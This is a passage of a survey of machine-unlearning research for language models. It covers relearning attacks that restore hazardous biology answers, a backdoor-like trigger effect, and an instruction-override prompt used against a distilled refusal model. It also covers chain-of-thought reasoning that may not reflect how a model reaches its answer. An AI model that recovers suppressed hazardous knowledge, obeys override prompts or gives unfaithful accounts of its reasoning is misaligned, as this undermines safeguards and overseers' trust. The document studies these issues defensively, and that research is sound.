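NPO and SimNPO act on every word of a forget answer, including words that reveal nothing specific. In "The author was born in Kuwait City", only the last two words are specific to the author. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, argue that acting on the other words causes much of NPO's damage to utility. In their run on TOFU's 5% task, NPO cut utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Fan and colleagues' tuned run with a retain loss ended at 0.57, so the size of the damage depends heavily on the setup.

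Zhou and colleagues separate unwanted words from general ones either by using GPT-4 to label them or by hiding each word in turn and checking whether DistilBERT, a small language model, can predict it. A word it predicts correctly counts as general. DistilBERT would probably predict "born" in the example but not "Kuwait".

Applying NPO only to the unwanted words wasn't enough. Utility still fell by 74%, and the general words became less likely even though the loss no longer targeted them. Adding ordinary training on the general words slowed the decline. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to softmax, because NPO can make a word less likely by raising the scores of other words. Their final method, targeted preference optimisation (TPO), therefore works on the scores themselves:

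loss on unwanted words = −(2/β) log σ(β × average of (z_ref − z))

where z is the model's score for the unwanted word before softmax and z_ref is the reference model's score. Combined with training on the general words, TPO matched NPO's forget quality and kept most of the utility. The loss has a loophole, since lowering the scores of all words equally would satisfy it without changing any probability. TPO's forget quality suggests that training did not simply take that route. The extra cost is the labelling, though Zhou and colleagues found that merely sparing function words such as "the" and "is" already helps.

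TPO may also be harder to undo. Yoon and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly suppresses the sentence template that answers share, so retraining on the template brings the names back. TPO instead trains the model to keep the template and forget the name, but only a relearning test could show whether the names stay forgotten.

### Where a model goes when told only what to avoid

NPO does not specify a replacement for the forgotten answer, but the softmax makes some replacements more likely than others. A gradient step on the scores lowers the rejected word's score and raises every other word's score in proportion to that word's current probability. Suppose a model gives "baker" a probability of 0.6, "tailor" 0.3 and "smith" 0.1. One step of size 1 against "baker" changes these to about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, so the second most likely word gains the most. However, training changes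 shared weights rather than the scores directly, so this pattern need not last beyond one step.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, examine whether it lasts over a whole run. They use the final model's answers to held-out questions as a reference point. At each earlier checkpoint, they take the dot product of two gradients, one from the loss on those answers and one from the training objective. If the product is positive, the next training step should make the final model's answers more likely.

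The study ran NPO on TOFU's 5% task with two small Llama models for 70 steps and checked every ten. The values were positive across the checkpoints, which the study interpreted as a sign of a stable implicit target. Their steadiness is more informative than their average, which is almost guaranteed to be positive because the steps have to add up to the final model. Negative learning behaved differently in DPO, where the model also trains on preferred answers. On prompts like those in training, most of the effect came from the preferred answers. The rejected answers helped steer the model only late in training, and only on prompts from a different data set.

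The endpoint here is the NPO model's final answers, so a model can move steadily towards them even if a retrained model would never give them.

### Flatter loss surfaces and random noise

Retraining on a few examples can undo NPO. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make Zephyr forget WMDP's biology material. One pass of training on 20 to 60 examples from the forget set brought back harmful answers like the original model's.

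Their remedy prepares the model for small changes to its weights. It minimises the highest forget loss found anywhere within a distance ρ of the current weights. Searching that whole region would take too much computation, so sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes a single step of length ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This approximately minimises

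forget loss + ρ × length of its gradient

With ρ at 0.05, weights with a forget loss of 0.10 and a gradient of length 5 score 0.35, while weights with a loss of 0.20 and a gradient of length 1 score 0.25. SAM selects the second set of weights because its score is lower. These weights forget slightly less, but the loss around them is flatter, so a relearning step undoes less of the forgetting.

Fan, Jia and colleagues also flattened the loss by averaging it over random noise in the weights, and by averaging the weights from different training steps. SAM and the other smoothing methods consistently slowed relearning on WMDP and MUSE. SAM requires a second gradient calculation on the forget set at every step. It also protects the model only within the flat region, which an attacker can leave by training for longer, and its objective does not require the knowledge to be gone from that region.

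Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, show that a single word from the forget set can make an unlearned model fail on a harmless question. They compare the word to the trigger in a backdoor attack, where an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain phrase. Their method adds small random noise to the model's activations on retain examples during unlearning, so that it learns to answer despite the noise. The model then failed less often on ordinary questions, without forgetting less of what it was meant to forget, and the method adds little computation. It protects retained knowledge but was not designed to make relearning harder.

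### Layered unlearning

Deeb and Roger had shown that retraining on some forgotten facts brings back others. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that ordinary unlearning creates one shared inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses all the forgotten answers. Retraining on any part of the forget set switches it off. Their method tries to create several inhibitors by splitting the forget set into groups and unlearning in stages. With three groups:

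1. Forget A, while training the model to keep B, C and the retain set.
2. Forget A and B, while keeping C and the retain set.
3. Forget A, B and C, while keeping the retain set.

If the idea is right, the first stage adds an inhibitor that covers A, the second adds one that covers A and B, and the third adds one that covers A, B and C. Retraining on B should switch off the two that cover B and leave the one that covers only A, so C would return but A would not. Retraining on C should switch off only the third inhibitor, and retraining on A should switch off all three.

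Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this with RMU on Zephyr and WMDP, retraining the model on multiple-choice questions. Each cell shows the accuracy after ordinary RMU, then after layered RMU; random guessing would score 0.25.

| Retrained on | Inhibitors left | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | – | 0.41, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.50 |
| B | A | 0.41, 0.31 | – | 0.46, 0.50 |
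| C | A; A and B | 0.43, 0.26 | 0.39, 0.34 | – |

The pattern fits the prediction well. Layering helped in the three cells where an inhibitor should remain, and by no more than a point elsewhere. With SimNPO, the protection was more even. Accuracy on the other groups was 0.40 to 0.45 with layering and 0.47 to 0.54 without it, whichever group the model was retrained on.

Layered RMU resisted retraining on plain text less well than retraining on multiple-choice questions. When Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues retrained it on the source documents for C, accuracy on A rose to 0.36, compared with 0.50 for ordinary RMU. Layering also takes more computation, and every stage needs its own tuning. The model must distinguish every pair of groups, and the number of pairs grows from three with three groups to 45 with ten. The comparison allowed models to lose up to 10% of their accuracy on the retain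 set.

Even when the method works, its designers describe it as a better form of suppression. The suppressed knowledge remains in the model, and an attacker who has examples from A can still recover much of B and C.

### Distilling into fresh weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that training a model to match the outputs of one that lacks some knowledge does not remove that knowledge. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's predictions in both languages until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. By the usual standard, this is almost perfect unlearning of Korean.

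They next trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The imitator learned it much faster than the control. A third model, which had received the same imitation training but started from random weights, learned at about the control's pace. The results were similar when the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. In each case the imitators had nearly the same outputs, so the difference in speed must come from what their starting weights contained.

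This suggests unlearning first and then distilling, which means training a fresh network to copy the predictions of the unlearned model (the teacher). Lee, Foote and colleagues tried this after gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes predictions on forget data as uncertain as possible. The copies relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than their teachers did, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. A bad teacher limits the result. In arithmetic, the RMU model kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and its copy was less robust than the others. Lee, Foote and colleagues did not use an NPO model as a teacher.

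Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old network to destroy and β sets the scale of the noise. Distillation then trains the damaged network to behave like the unlearned one. A higher α makes relearning slower but requires more repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. Only 0.01% of the training data needed labels. Matching the retrained model is stronger evidence of removal than a higher TOFU score, because the retrained model never learned the material. But using most of the computation of a full training run removes much of the reason for approximate unlearning, unless the developer was going to distil the model anyway.

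Distillation alone doesn't guarantee this kind of robustness. *DUET* (2026) trains a student model to reproduce the refusals of a teacher prompted not to discuss Harry Potter. A prompt to ignore earlier instructions raised the teacher's score on questions about the books from 4.5 to 37.6, but the student's only from 6.0 to 7.3. The student's refusal is trained into its weights, so the prompt did little to override it. This is weak evidence that the student would also resist fine-tuning, because a model can learn to refuse questions and still know the answers.

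### Arithmetic on stored checkpoints

Developers usually save copies of a model during training. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Past*, use a copy from before the model saw the forget set. They fine-tune it on the forget set, record how each weight changes, and subtract a multiple of that change from the final model:

new weights = final weights − α × (checkpoint after forget set − checkpoint before)

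If a weight goes from 1.0 to 1.3 in the old copy and is 2.0 in the final model, subtracting the change with α = 1 gives 1.7. A similar term can add back the change from training on retain data. The old copy matters because a model that already knows the forget set changes differently when trained on that set again.

On TOFU's 10% task, the subtraction method came closer to the retrained model than NPO did. Rezaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of several candidate answers most resembled the unlearned model's. When the method used the checkpoint from just before the TOFU training, GPT-4o picked the retrained model's answer for 42% of the questions, compared with 30% for NPO and 8% for RMU. The RESTOR benchmark trains a model on false statements about well-known entities, which lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 64.8% to 44.3%. Subtracting the change restored accuracy to 64.0%, while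 NPO, which lowers the probability of the false statements but doesn't bring back the facts they displaced, reached only 48.5%.

The computation grows only with the size of the forget set, but the method requires a suitable checkpoint. On TOFU, checkpoints from about 100 to 300 billion tokens earlier worked nearly as well as the last one, while one from 3.5 trillion tokens earlier reduced accuracy on the remaining authors. The main experiments measure outputs and signs that the model was trained on the forget set, but they don't test relearning. The method could plausibly remove the knowledge because it changes the weights along a direction that the forget data produced, but Lee, Foote and colleagues' imitator shows why similar outputs can't prove removal.

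### Twelve methods compared

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compares many of these methods on one task, WMDP biology with Llama 3 8B. (The study dates from 2025; the conference version is due in February 2027.) The study groups twelve methods into three families. Divergence methods, such as NPO and SimNPO, push the model's predictions away from the original ones. Representation methods, such as RMU, disturb the model's activations. Rejection methods, including DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, train the model to refuse.

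Besides multiple-choice questions, they asked for free-text answers and had another model judge whether each contained the correct fact. The original model scored 0.70. NPO cut this to 0.02 and SimNPO to 0.00, compared with 0.16 for RMU and 0.24 for DPO. But NPO scored low partly because its output was broken. It answered one question about synthesising viruses with "@nate" repeated five times. The divergence methods also lost far more ability on free-text tasks than on multiple-choice ones. DPO stayed close to the original model on the free-text tasks, and RMU had the best overall balance between forgetting and utility.

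Adding SAM to NPO generally made it more robust, as did adding a penalty meant to keep the forgetting stable under later fine-tuning. The penalty used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was also one of the three data sets in the fine-tuning test, which made that part of the test easier for this method. Latent adversarial training, which trains the model against worst-case changes to its activations, did not consistently improve RMU. TAR, which simulates tampering during training, made forgetting more robust but lost much of RMU's ability to write useful answers.

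Fan, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B:

| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions, after unlearning | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Hazardous questions, after relearning on the forget set | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| After fine-tuning on sentence logic (MNLI) | 0.70 | 0.35 |
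| After fine-tuning on film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 0.53 | 0.36 |

The MMLU scores are similar, yet the NPO model could no longer solve any of the mathematics problems. NPO was slightly more resistant to retraining on the forget set, but those texts may teach some of the answers again. Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks gives clearer evidence. Film reviews contain no virology, so when training on them raises the NPO model's accuracy from 0.36 to 0.53, the extra knowledge must already have been in its weights. RMU's accuracy barely changed after the same fine-tuning. Its forgetting is therefore more stable in ordinary use, but this doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, because a different kind of training could still recover it.

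## Unlearning used to trace training data and explain outputs, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can also use unlearning as an experiment. They remove something, X, from a model and see whether a behaviour, Y, changes. If Y changes and nothing else has, Y depended on X. X may be a set of training data, a feature of the input, a scientific result or a step in the model's written reasoning.

The result is misleading if the unlearning also damages other abilities or leaves much of X behind. Researchers can check for this damage by also testing an unrelated ability.

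Even perfect unlearning shows only what a model can't do without a given set of training data, which may be less than the model learned from that data. For example, a model that learned the same things about baking from cookery books and websites will still answer questions about baking after unlearning the books, as would a model retrained without them.

Retraining a model without particular training data shows how that data affected the model, which unlearning tries to estimate. Where retraining is feasible, researchers can use it to check how accurate the estimate is.

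### Which training data mattered

Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, wanted to know which training sets lead a language model to produce toxic, biased or false text. They define the influence of a training set as

influence = test loss of the retrained model − test loss of the original model

where the test set contains, for example, toxic sentences. A large positive value means that a model trained without the data finds such sentences less likely. When they leave out one training set, they keep the number of training steps the same and draw more from the others. Otherwise large training sets would look influential merely because leaving them out shortens the training.

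The UnTrac method replaces the retrained model with an unlearned one. It applies gradient ascent to one training set, measures the rise in test loss, then returns to the original model and repeats this for the next set. If unlearning a news collection raises the loss on toxic text from 3.0 to 3.2, and unlearning a set of novels raises it to 3.9, the novels get the higher score. UnTrac has no retain term, so ascent may also damage the model in general, but damage that adds the same amount to every score doesn't affect the comparison between training sets.

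UnTrac needs a separate unlearning run for each training set. UnTrac-Inv reverses the direction. It unlearns the test set once and measures how much the loss rises on each training set, and measuring a loss takes far less computation than training. The reversal works because one small step of ascent on a training example raises the loss on a test example by about

learning rate × (training gradient · test gradient)

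and a dot product is the same in either order. If the two gradients are (1, 2) and (3, 1), their dot product is 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, unlearning either example raises the loss on the other by about 0.05. After several steps the two procedures have reached different weights and the symmetry breaks down, so UnTrac-Inv should work best with few steps and large batches.

Older methods of estimating influence use gradients without unlearning. The simplest takes this dot product at the end of training. TracIn adds up such products over copies of the model saved during training, and influence functions correct the dot product with the inverse Hessian, as certified removal does. Isonuma and Titov show that the simple dot product and influence functions both approximate a single step of unlearning. In their tests, one step was too few, even for UnTrac.

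For the main test, they trained OPT-125M, a very small language model, on eight text collections, then retrained it eight times, leaving out a different collection each time. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the influence measured by retraining. Its last column shows the best result from five older methods for each row, which slightly favours them in the comparison.

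| Collections | Test set | UnTrac | UnTrac-Inv | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes | Toxic text | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Equal sizes | Gender bias | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Equal sizes | False answers | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Unequal sizes | Toxic text | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Unequal sizes | Gender bias | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Unequal sizes | False answers | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

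The unlearning methods do better overall, most clearly on toxic text, where the collections differed most in their real influence. But a correlation of 0.4 is modest, and with only eight collections none of these correlations can be statistically significant. Isonuma and Titov split each test set into parts and averaged the results, which reduces noise but doesn't add collections. They also chose their settings on the toxic-text task, so its scores are less independent than the others.

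Those settings strongly affect the results. On toxic text with equal collections, UnTrac's correlation was 0.42 with the Adam optimiser and −0.15 with plain gradient ascent. UnTrac did well at higher learning rates and improved with more passes through the data. UnTrac-Inv did poorly with one example per batch, while with 256 it improved for several passes and then got worse. Someone who can't retrain the model has no way to see that peak. Isonuma and Titov don't present either method as ready for practical use.

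They also checked whether unlearning one task would damage another just because the answers look alike. They trained a 3-billion-weight model on four small tasks: giving the next number or the length of a word, in digits or in words. The test task was to give the next number in digits. Both methods correctly rated the two next-number tasks as more influential than the two word-length tasks. But UnTrac's scores partly reflected the shared answer format, overrating the word-length task with answers in digits. On a standardised scale, UnTrac gave that task −0.57 and the version with answers in words −1.21, while retraining gave −1.06 and −0.89.

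### Leaving out a whole group of images

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, apply the idea to image generators. They ask how much less likely a generated picture would have been if the model had never seen, say, any horses. They use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until an image is left. Computing the exact probability of an image is slow, so they use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a cheaper quantity that never exceeds the log probability. The score of a group is

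score = ELBO under the original model − ELBO under the model without the group

If a picture's ELBO is −3.0 under the original model, −3.8 without horses and −3.1 without cars, horses score 0.8 and cars 0.1.

Unlike gradient ascent and NPO, GUDA's unlearning step is designed to move the model toward one retrained on the retain set alone. Murata and colleagues add noise to an image of a horse, then train the model to remove the noise as if the image had come from the retain set. The training target is an average over retained images, weighted by how likely each was to have turned into that noisy image. In its full form, this objective is equivalent on average to training on the retain set alone. They use a version that needs less computation because it uses only the nearest retained images and drops a correction factor. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close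 to the reference model's.

They first tested this on CIFAR-10, whose small photographs fall into ten classes. They retrained the generator ten times with one class left out, and checked how often each method agreed with retraining about which class had contributed most to a generated image:

| Method | Agreement on the top class | Time for 2,048 images |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 hours |
| DAS (gradients) | 71.6% | 35 hours |
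| Image similarity | 66.2% | under a minute |
| GUDA with a different unlearning loss | 61.9% | 1.5 hours |
| Retraining | 100% by definition | 208 hours |

GUDA and DAS are almost equally accurate, so GUDA's main advantage is speed. The fourth row matters more for unlearning as an experimental tool. It uses the loss from ESD, an earlier method for erasing concepts from image generators. With that loss, the experiment was less accurate than checking which class the picture resembles. Even with the better loss, GUDA's ranking of all ten classes had an average rank correlation of only 0.27 with the ranking from retraining.

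The second test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model that Murata and colleagues had fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles. For comparison, retraining meant repeating the fine-tuning without one style. A prompt that describes the omitted style is unlike any in that model's fine-tuning data, so to unlearn a style they replaced the style words with those of a retained style and trained the model to respond to the original prompt as it had to the altered one. GUDA's top style out of 16 candidates matched the one from retraining for 45.6% of the images, compared with 33.8% for image similarity. Stable Diffusion's original training data probably included similar art, whose influence the test doesn't measure.

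Murata and colleagues also tried a 2024 method that, like UnTrac-Inv, works in reverse. It unlearns the generated image and looks for the training images whose loss rises. It agreed with retraining on the top style for only 4.7% of the images, slightly less than chance, and took 159 hours, compared with nine for GUDA. Working in reverse saves computation only when there are fewer things to explain than groups of training data. Isonuma and Titov had eight collections for each test set, whereas this test had 320 images and 16 styles, so unlearning the styles took far less computation. The method may have been inaccurate because it unlearns a single image, which gives a much noisier signal than a whole test set.

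### Which parts of an image, or of a network, mattered

Some explanations concern one output and the input that led to it. If a classifier labels a photograph "boat", a user may want to know which pixels led to that label. Integrated gradients, an established method, compares the photograph with a baseline image that is supposed to contain nothing of interest. It moves from the baseline to the photograph in a straight line and gives each pixel the score

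(pixel − baseline pixel) × average gradient along the line

where the gradient is the rate at which the classifier's confidence in the label changes with that pixel.

The usual baseline is a black image. If part of the boat's hull is black, the first factor is zero, so those pixels score zero however much the classifier relies on them. A blurred copy of the photograph works badly as a baseline when the photograph is already blurred, and a baseline of noise gives neighbouring pixels of the same object very different scores.

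Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, use unlearning to make a baseline for each photograph:

1. Take one step of gradient ascent on the classifier's weights, to make it less confident about this photograph.
2. Search for a slightly altered photograph on which the original classifier gives the same predictions as the unlearned classifier gives on the real one.
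3. Discard the unlearned classifier and compute integrated gradients from the altered photograph to the real one.

If the original classifier assigns "boat" a probability of 90% and the unlearned copy assigns it 30%, the method searches for a slightly altered image for which the original also assigns "boat" 30%. It matches the probabilities of all the classes by minimising the KL divergence, and keeps the total alteration to a fixed small size.

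Choi and colleagues tested six image classifiers. Confidence should rise steadily along the path from the baseline to the photograph. The correlation between position on the path and confidence was 0.89 to 0.99 for the unlearned baseline, compared with 0.28 to 0.88 for the black baseline. This result is partly built into the method, since step 2 looks for a nearby image with lower confidence. A more independent test adds pixels to an empty image in order of their scores and records the average confidence, which is high if the method has found the important pixels. The unlearned baseline scored between 0.56 and 0.71, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 for the black baseline, and beat all six other methods on every classifier.

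On a test of whether pixel scores predict the effect of changing groups of pixels, it was best or tied on five classifiers of the six, but the correlations were only 0.06 to 0.18. The explanations also held up better when Choi and colleagues altered photographs to disturb them without changing the label. The correlation between the old and new pixel scores was 0.27 to 0.32, and no other method exceeded 0.15. (Two of the classifiers have identical figures for every method in this test, probably because of a copying error.)

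This use requires much less of unlearning than tracing training data does. One step of ascent only has to indicate a direction in which confidence falls, and the classifier does not have to forget anything permanently. The altered photograph is the weak point, because a very small alteration can lower a classifier's confidence while leaving the boat clearly visible, as in adversarial attacks. The result is then hardly an image without a boat.

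In 2023 an interpretability researcher proposed using unlearning to test explanations. Suppose a method identifies certain neurons as responsible for writing Python code. If it's right, disabling them should ruin the model's Python and leave its English alone. If accuracy drops by 40 points on Python and 5 on English, the method scores 35, the difference between the two. Repeating this with more and more neurons disabled gives a curve of scores, and its highest point can serve as the final score. The proposal also measures how long the model takes to relearn Python, since a method may have found one small but essential part and left most of what the model uses for Python intact.

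Such scores would let researchers compare methods that otherwise have no common measure. They are meaningful only if nobody trains the model to score well, because training could add a mechanism that recognises Python and produces noise. A high score also shows only that the model needs those neurons for Python, so an explanation of how the neurons produce Python could still be wrong.

### Recall or derivation

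When a model proves a theorem, it may have worked out the proof or remembered it. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes to find out by making the model forget the theorem and asking for it again. Forgetting the statement alone would not be enough, so Yang defines a forget-closure, which also includes:

- paraphrases and other names for the result;
- published proofs and code;
- lemmas from which the result follows;
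- longer chains of facts from which the model could reconstruct it.

After unlearning the whole closure, researchers would check for leaks with reworded and multi-step questions, probes of the activations and a relearning test. They would then give the model the permitted axioms and tools and have it try to derive the result. The attempt would count as a success if a proof assistant such as Lean verified every step of the formal proof.

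Yang suggests starting with a medium-difficulty theorem and the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a string in a text. The algorithm uses a table of repeated patterns in the string to avoid rereading text it has already matched. Researchers would remove the algorithm, its explanations and its code from the model, then test the program the model writes for correctness and speed. *Unlearning as Ablation* is a position paper and reports no experiment.

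The closure is hard to define because the axioms also imply the theorem, and the model has to find a chain of steps from one to the other. Someone therefore has to decide which lemmas are part of the answer and which are ordinary tools. The test measures recall of a nearby lemma if the closure is too small, but if it's too large, even a competent mathematician with the same gaps might fail.

Yang takes success as evidence that the model can generate knowledge, and failure as a sign that it depended on stored fragments. Success is some evidence of this ability if the leak checks are good, but failure is harder to interpret because unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to reason. Yang would check for such damage with unrelated questions, such as some from MMLU, but Fan, Wang and colleagues found that a model can keep a good MMLU score after NPO and still lose its ability to solve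 school mathematics problems. A better control would be a similar theorem outside the closure, which the model should still be able to prove.

A more basic obstacle is that current methods may not be able to remove even one scientific claim. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built a benchmark of 438 claims from computer science, medicine and retracted papers. They took the claims from papers in Dolma, a public collection of training text used for the OLMo models. For each claim they wrote up to eight questions in four formats, such as multiple choice and true or false, and split the questions into two sets. They then unlearned one set and tested the model on both. If the claim had been removed, accuracy should have fallen on both.

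The table shows some of the results when the model unlearned the first set. Each cell gives the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after.

| Model and method | Subject | Unlearned questions | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, gradient difference | Computer science | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 | 58.8 → 56.4 |
| OLMo, NPO with retain loss | Computer science | 94.2 → 81.5 | 89.2 → 89.6 | 58.8 → 58.3 |
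| OLMo, gradient difference | Retracted papers | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| Llama, NPO with retain loss | Medicine | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 | 64.8 → 47.3 |
| Llama, NPO with retain loss | Retracted papers | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

With OLMo, unlearning mostly reduced accuracy only on the questions used for it. In the two Llama rows, accuracy also collapsed on the other questions, but MMLU scores fell by 14 to 17 points, so this was hardly a selective removal of claims. The scores of 15.4% and 12.8% are also below chance, since most of the questions offer only two or four options. Either the model was avoiding the right answer, which would mean it still had some information about it, or it no longer answered in the required form.

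Yang could reply that the forget-closure would contain both sets of questions, and Paul and colleagues found that more rewordings of a claim strengthened the forgetting. But nobody can list every wording of a theorem, let alone every route to it, so the test works only if forgetting spreads from the listed wordings to the unlisted ones. The study covers only models with 7 or 8 billion weights and methods that train on outputs, so larger models and methods like RMU might do better.

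Some of OLMo's correct answers after unlearning may be new inferences rather than knowledge that survived it. For example, one of the claims is that fine-tuning a multilingual text encoder on English job titles makes it better at ranking skills for English titles and worse for those in other languages. A model that was never trained on the paper could predict this, because narrow training often weakens a model elsewhere.

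Paul and colleagues tried to rule this out with two checks. OLMo predicted the benchmark's answers much better than answers about papers from 2025, which it could not have seen, with an average loss of 0.24 compared with 3.88. But they had kept only claims on which OLMo answered well, which probably accounts for part of the gap. They also put the options of ten multiple-choice questions in all 24 possible orders. Accuracy was 94.6% before unlearning and 47.5% after, so OLMo was not just favouring a position such as the first option. This second check doesn't separate memory from inference either. Yang's test would have the same problem, since it uses similar questions to certify that the model has forgotten the theorem.

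Recent AI results answer part of Yang's question without any unlearning. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open mathematical problems in a few months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody had published a proof for a model to remember. Models can therefore do more than repeat known results, but it remains unclear how much a given derivation depends on what the model recalls.

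A model's output can owe a good deal to particular papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in a later paper. The trick and both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two very different open problems. Sauer still calls the solutions deeply creative, and human mathematicians also build on tricks they have read about.

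Outsiders sometimes don't know what a model could have recalled. In September 2026, OpenAI's model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Alpöge, asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on the drafts they had put into Codex, its coding tool. According to Buckmaster's statement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI said that the model did not look up user data but didn't answer the question about training. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company denies any ties to other research. Outsiders couldn't use an unlearning experiment to settle whether the model trained on the drafts, because they would need both the drafts and the model's weights.

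Sauer's case would be easier to test, at least for OpenAI. Researchers could make the model unlearn the two papers, run it many times on the same open problems, and compare its success rate with that of a copy that had unlearned two unrelated papers. A lower rate would suggest that the solutions depended on the two original papers, but an unchanged rate would be only weak evidence that they didn't, because the model may have learned the trick elsewhere or kept it despite the unlearning.

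## Unlearning reasoning steps to test stated chains of thought, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Suppose a user asks whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model writes that he is a skilled rapper, that his lyrics are rarely about mathematics, and that the answer is no. It may have used those facts to reach the answer, or "no" may have been its most likely answer from the start, with the reasoning added as a plausible justification.

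Many earlier tests measure contextual faithfulness, which is whether changing the written reasoning in the prompt changes the answer. A researcher deletes a sentence or inserts a mistake, then gives the altered text back to the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues argue in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) that such tests can't show parametric faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning reflects knowledge in the weights that the model uses to answer. If the answer stays the same after a deletion, the model may have recovered the missing fact from its weights. If the answer changes after an inserted mistake, the model may just have followed the false text.

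Faithfulness by unlearning reasoning steps (FUR) changes a model's weights to make it unlearn one sentence of its own reasoning. The model then answers the same question again. The conference version, *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, won an Outstanding Paper award at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing.

### How FUR works

For each multiple-choice question, the procedure is:

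1. Have the model answer directly, then have it write a chain of thought and answer again. Keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. Split the chain of thought into sentences.
3. Unlearn one sentence, using NPO with a KL penalty.
4. Ask the question again, without any written reasoning.
5. Go back to the original weights and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next sentence.

Step 4 leaves out the reasoning because a model that could see it would not need to have the fact in its weights. The two answers in step 1 have to agree because, if they differ, the model probably reached them in different ways, and the direct answer can't be used to work out what the written reasoning depended on.

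The forget set is a single sentence, which follows the question, the options and the earlier sentences in the model's input. Tutek and colleagues apply the loss only to content words (nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and numbers). Before this change, unlearning often damaged the model's ability to write out reasoning at all. They skip sentences with fewer than two content tokens, such as a stray "1." from a numbered list.

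FUR also limits which weights can change. Each layer of the network contains an MLP, a block that processes one token at a time using two large weight matrices. FUR trains only the second matrix, because earlier research found that it stores facts. The KL penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones on four sentences of reasoning about other questions.

Unlearning takes five iterations of one update each, with β at 0.1. As always with NPO, the first update is a step of gradient ascent. The KL penalty has no effect on it because the model being trained is still identical to the original, so NPO's safeguards can help only in the last four updates. Tutek and colleagues also tried ROME and MEMIT, two methods that edit individual facts in a model, but these require facts in a fixed format and worked poorly with paraphrases.

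### Efficacy, specificity and two scores

A changed answer means little unless the model has unlearned the sentence and not much else. Tutek and colleagues measure the unlearning by

efficacy = (probability of the sentence before − probability after) ÷ probability before

If the probability falls from 0.20 to 0.12, efficacy is 40%. The researchers don't aim for 100%, because a model that could no longer produce the sentence would probably have lost some fluency.

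The paper describes the probability as adjusted for length, but the published formula divides the product of the token probabilities by the number of tokens, and this number cancels out of the ratio. The reported values level off at around 80% even when the model is badly damaged, so the code probably averages over the tokens in some other way.

The main check for damage is

specificity = share of 20 other questions whose answers stay the same

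The 20 questions come from the same data set. If one answer changes, specificity is 95%. For each model and data set, Tutek and colleagues chose the learning rate with the highest efficacy among those that kept specificity at about 95% or more. They also compared MMLU scores before and after unlearning for a sample of ten chains of thought.

The hard score applies to a whole chain of thought. It is 1 if unlearning at least one of the sentences, on its own, changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The soft score applies to one sentence:

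soft score = probability of the original answer before − probability after

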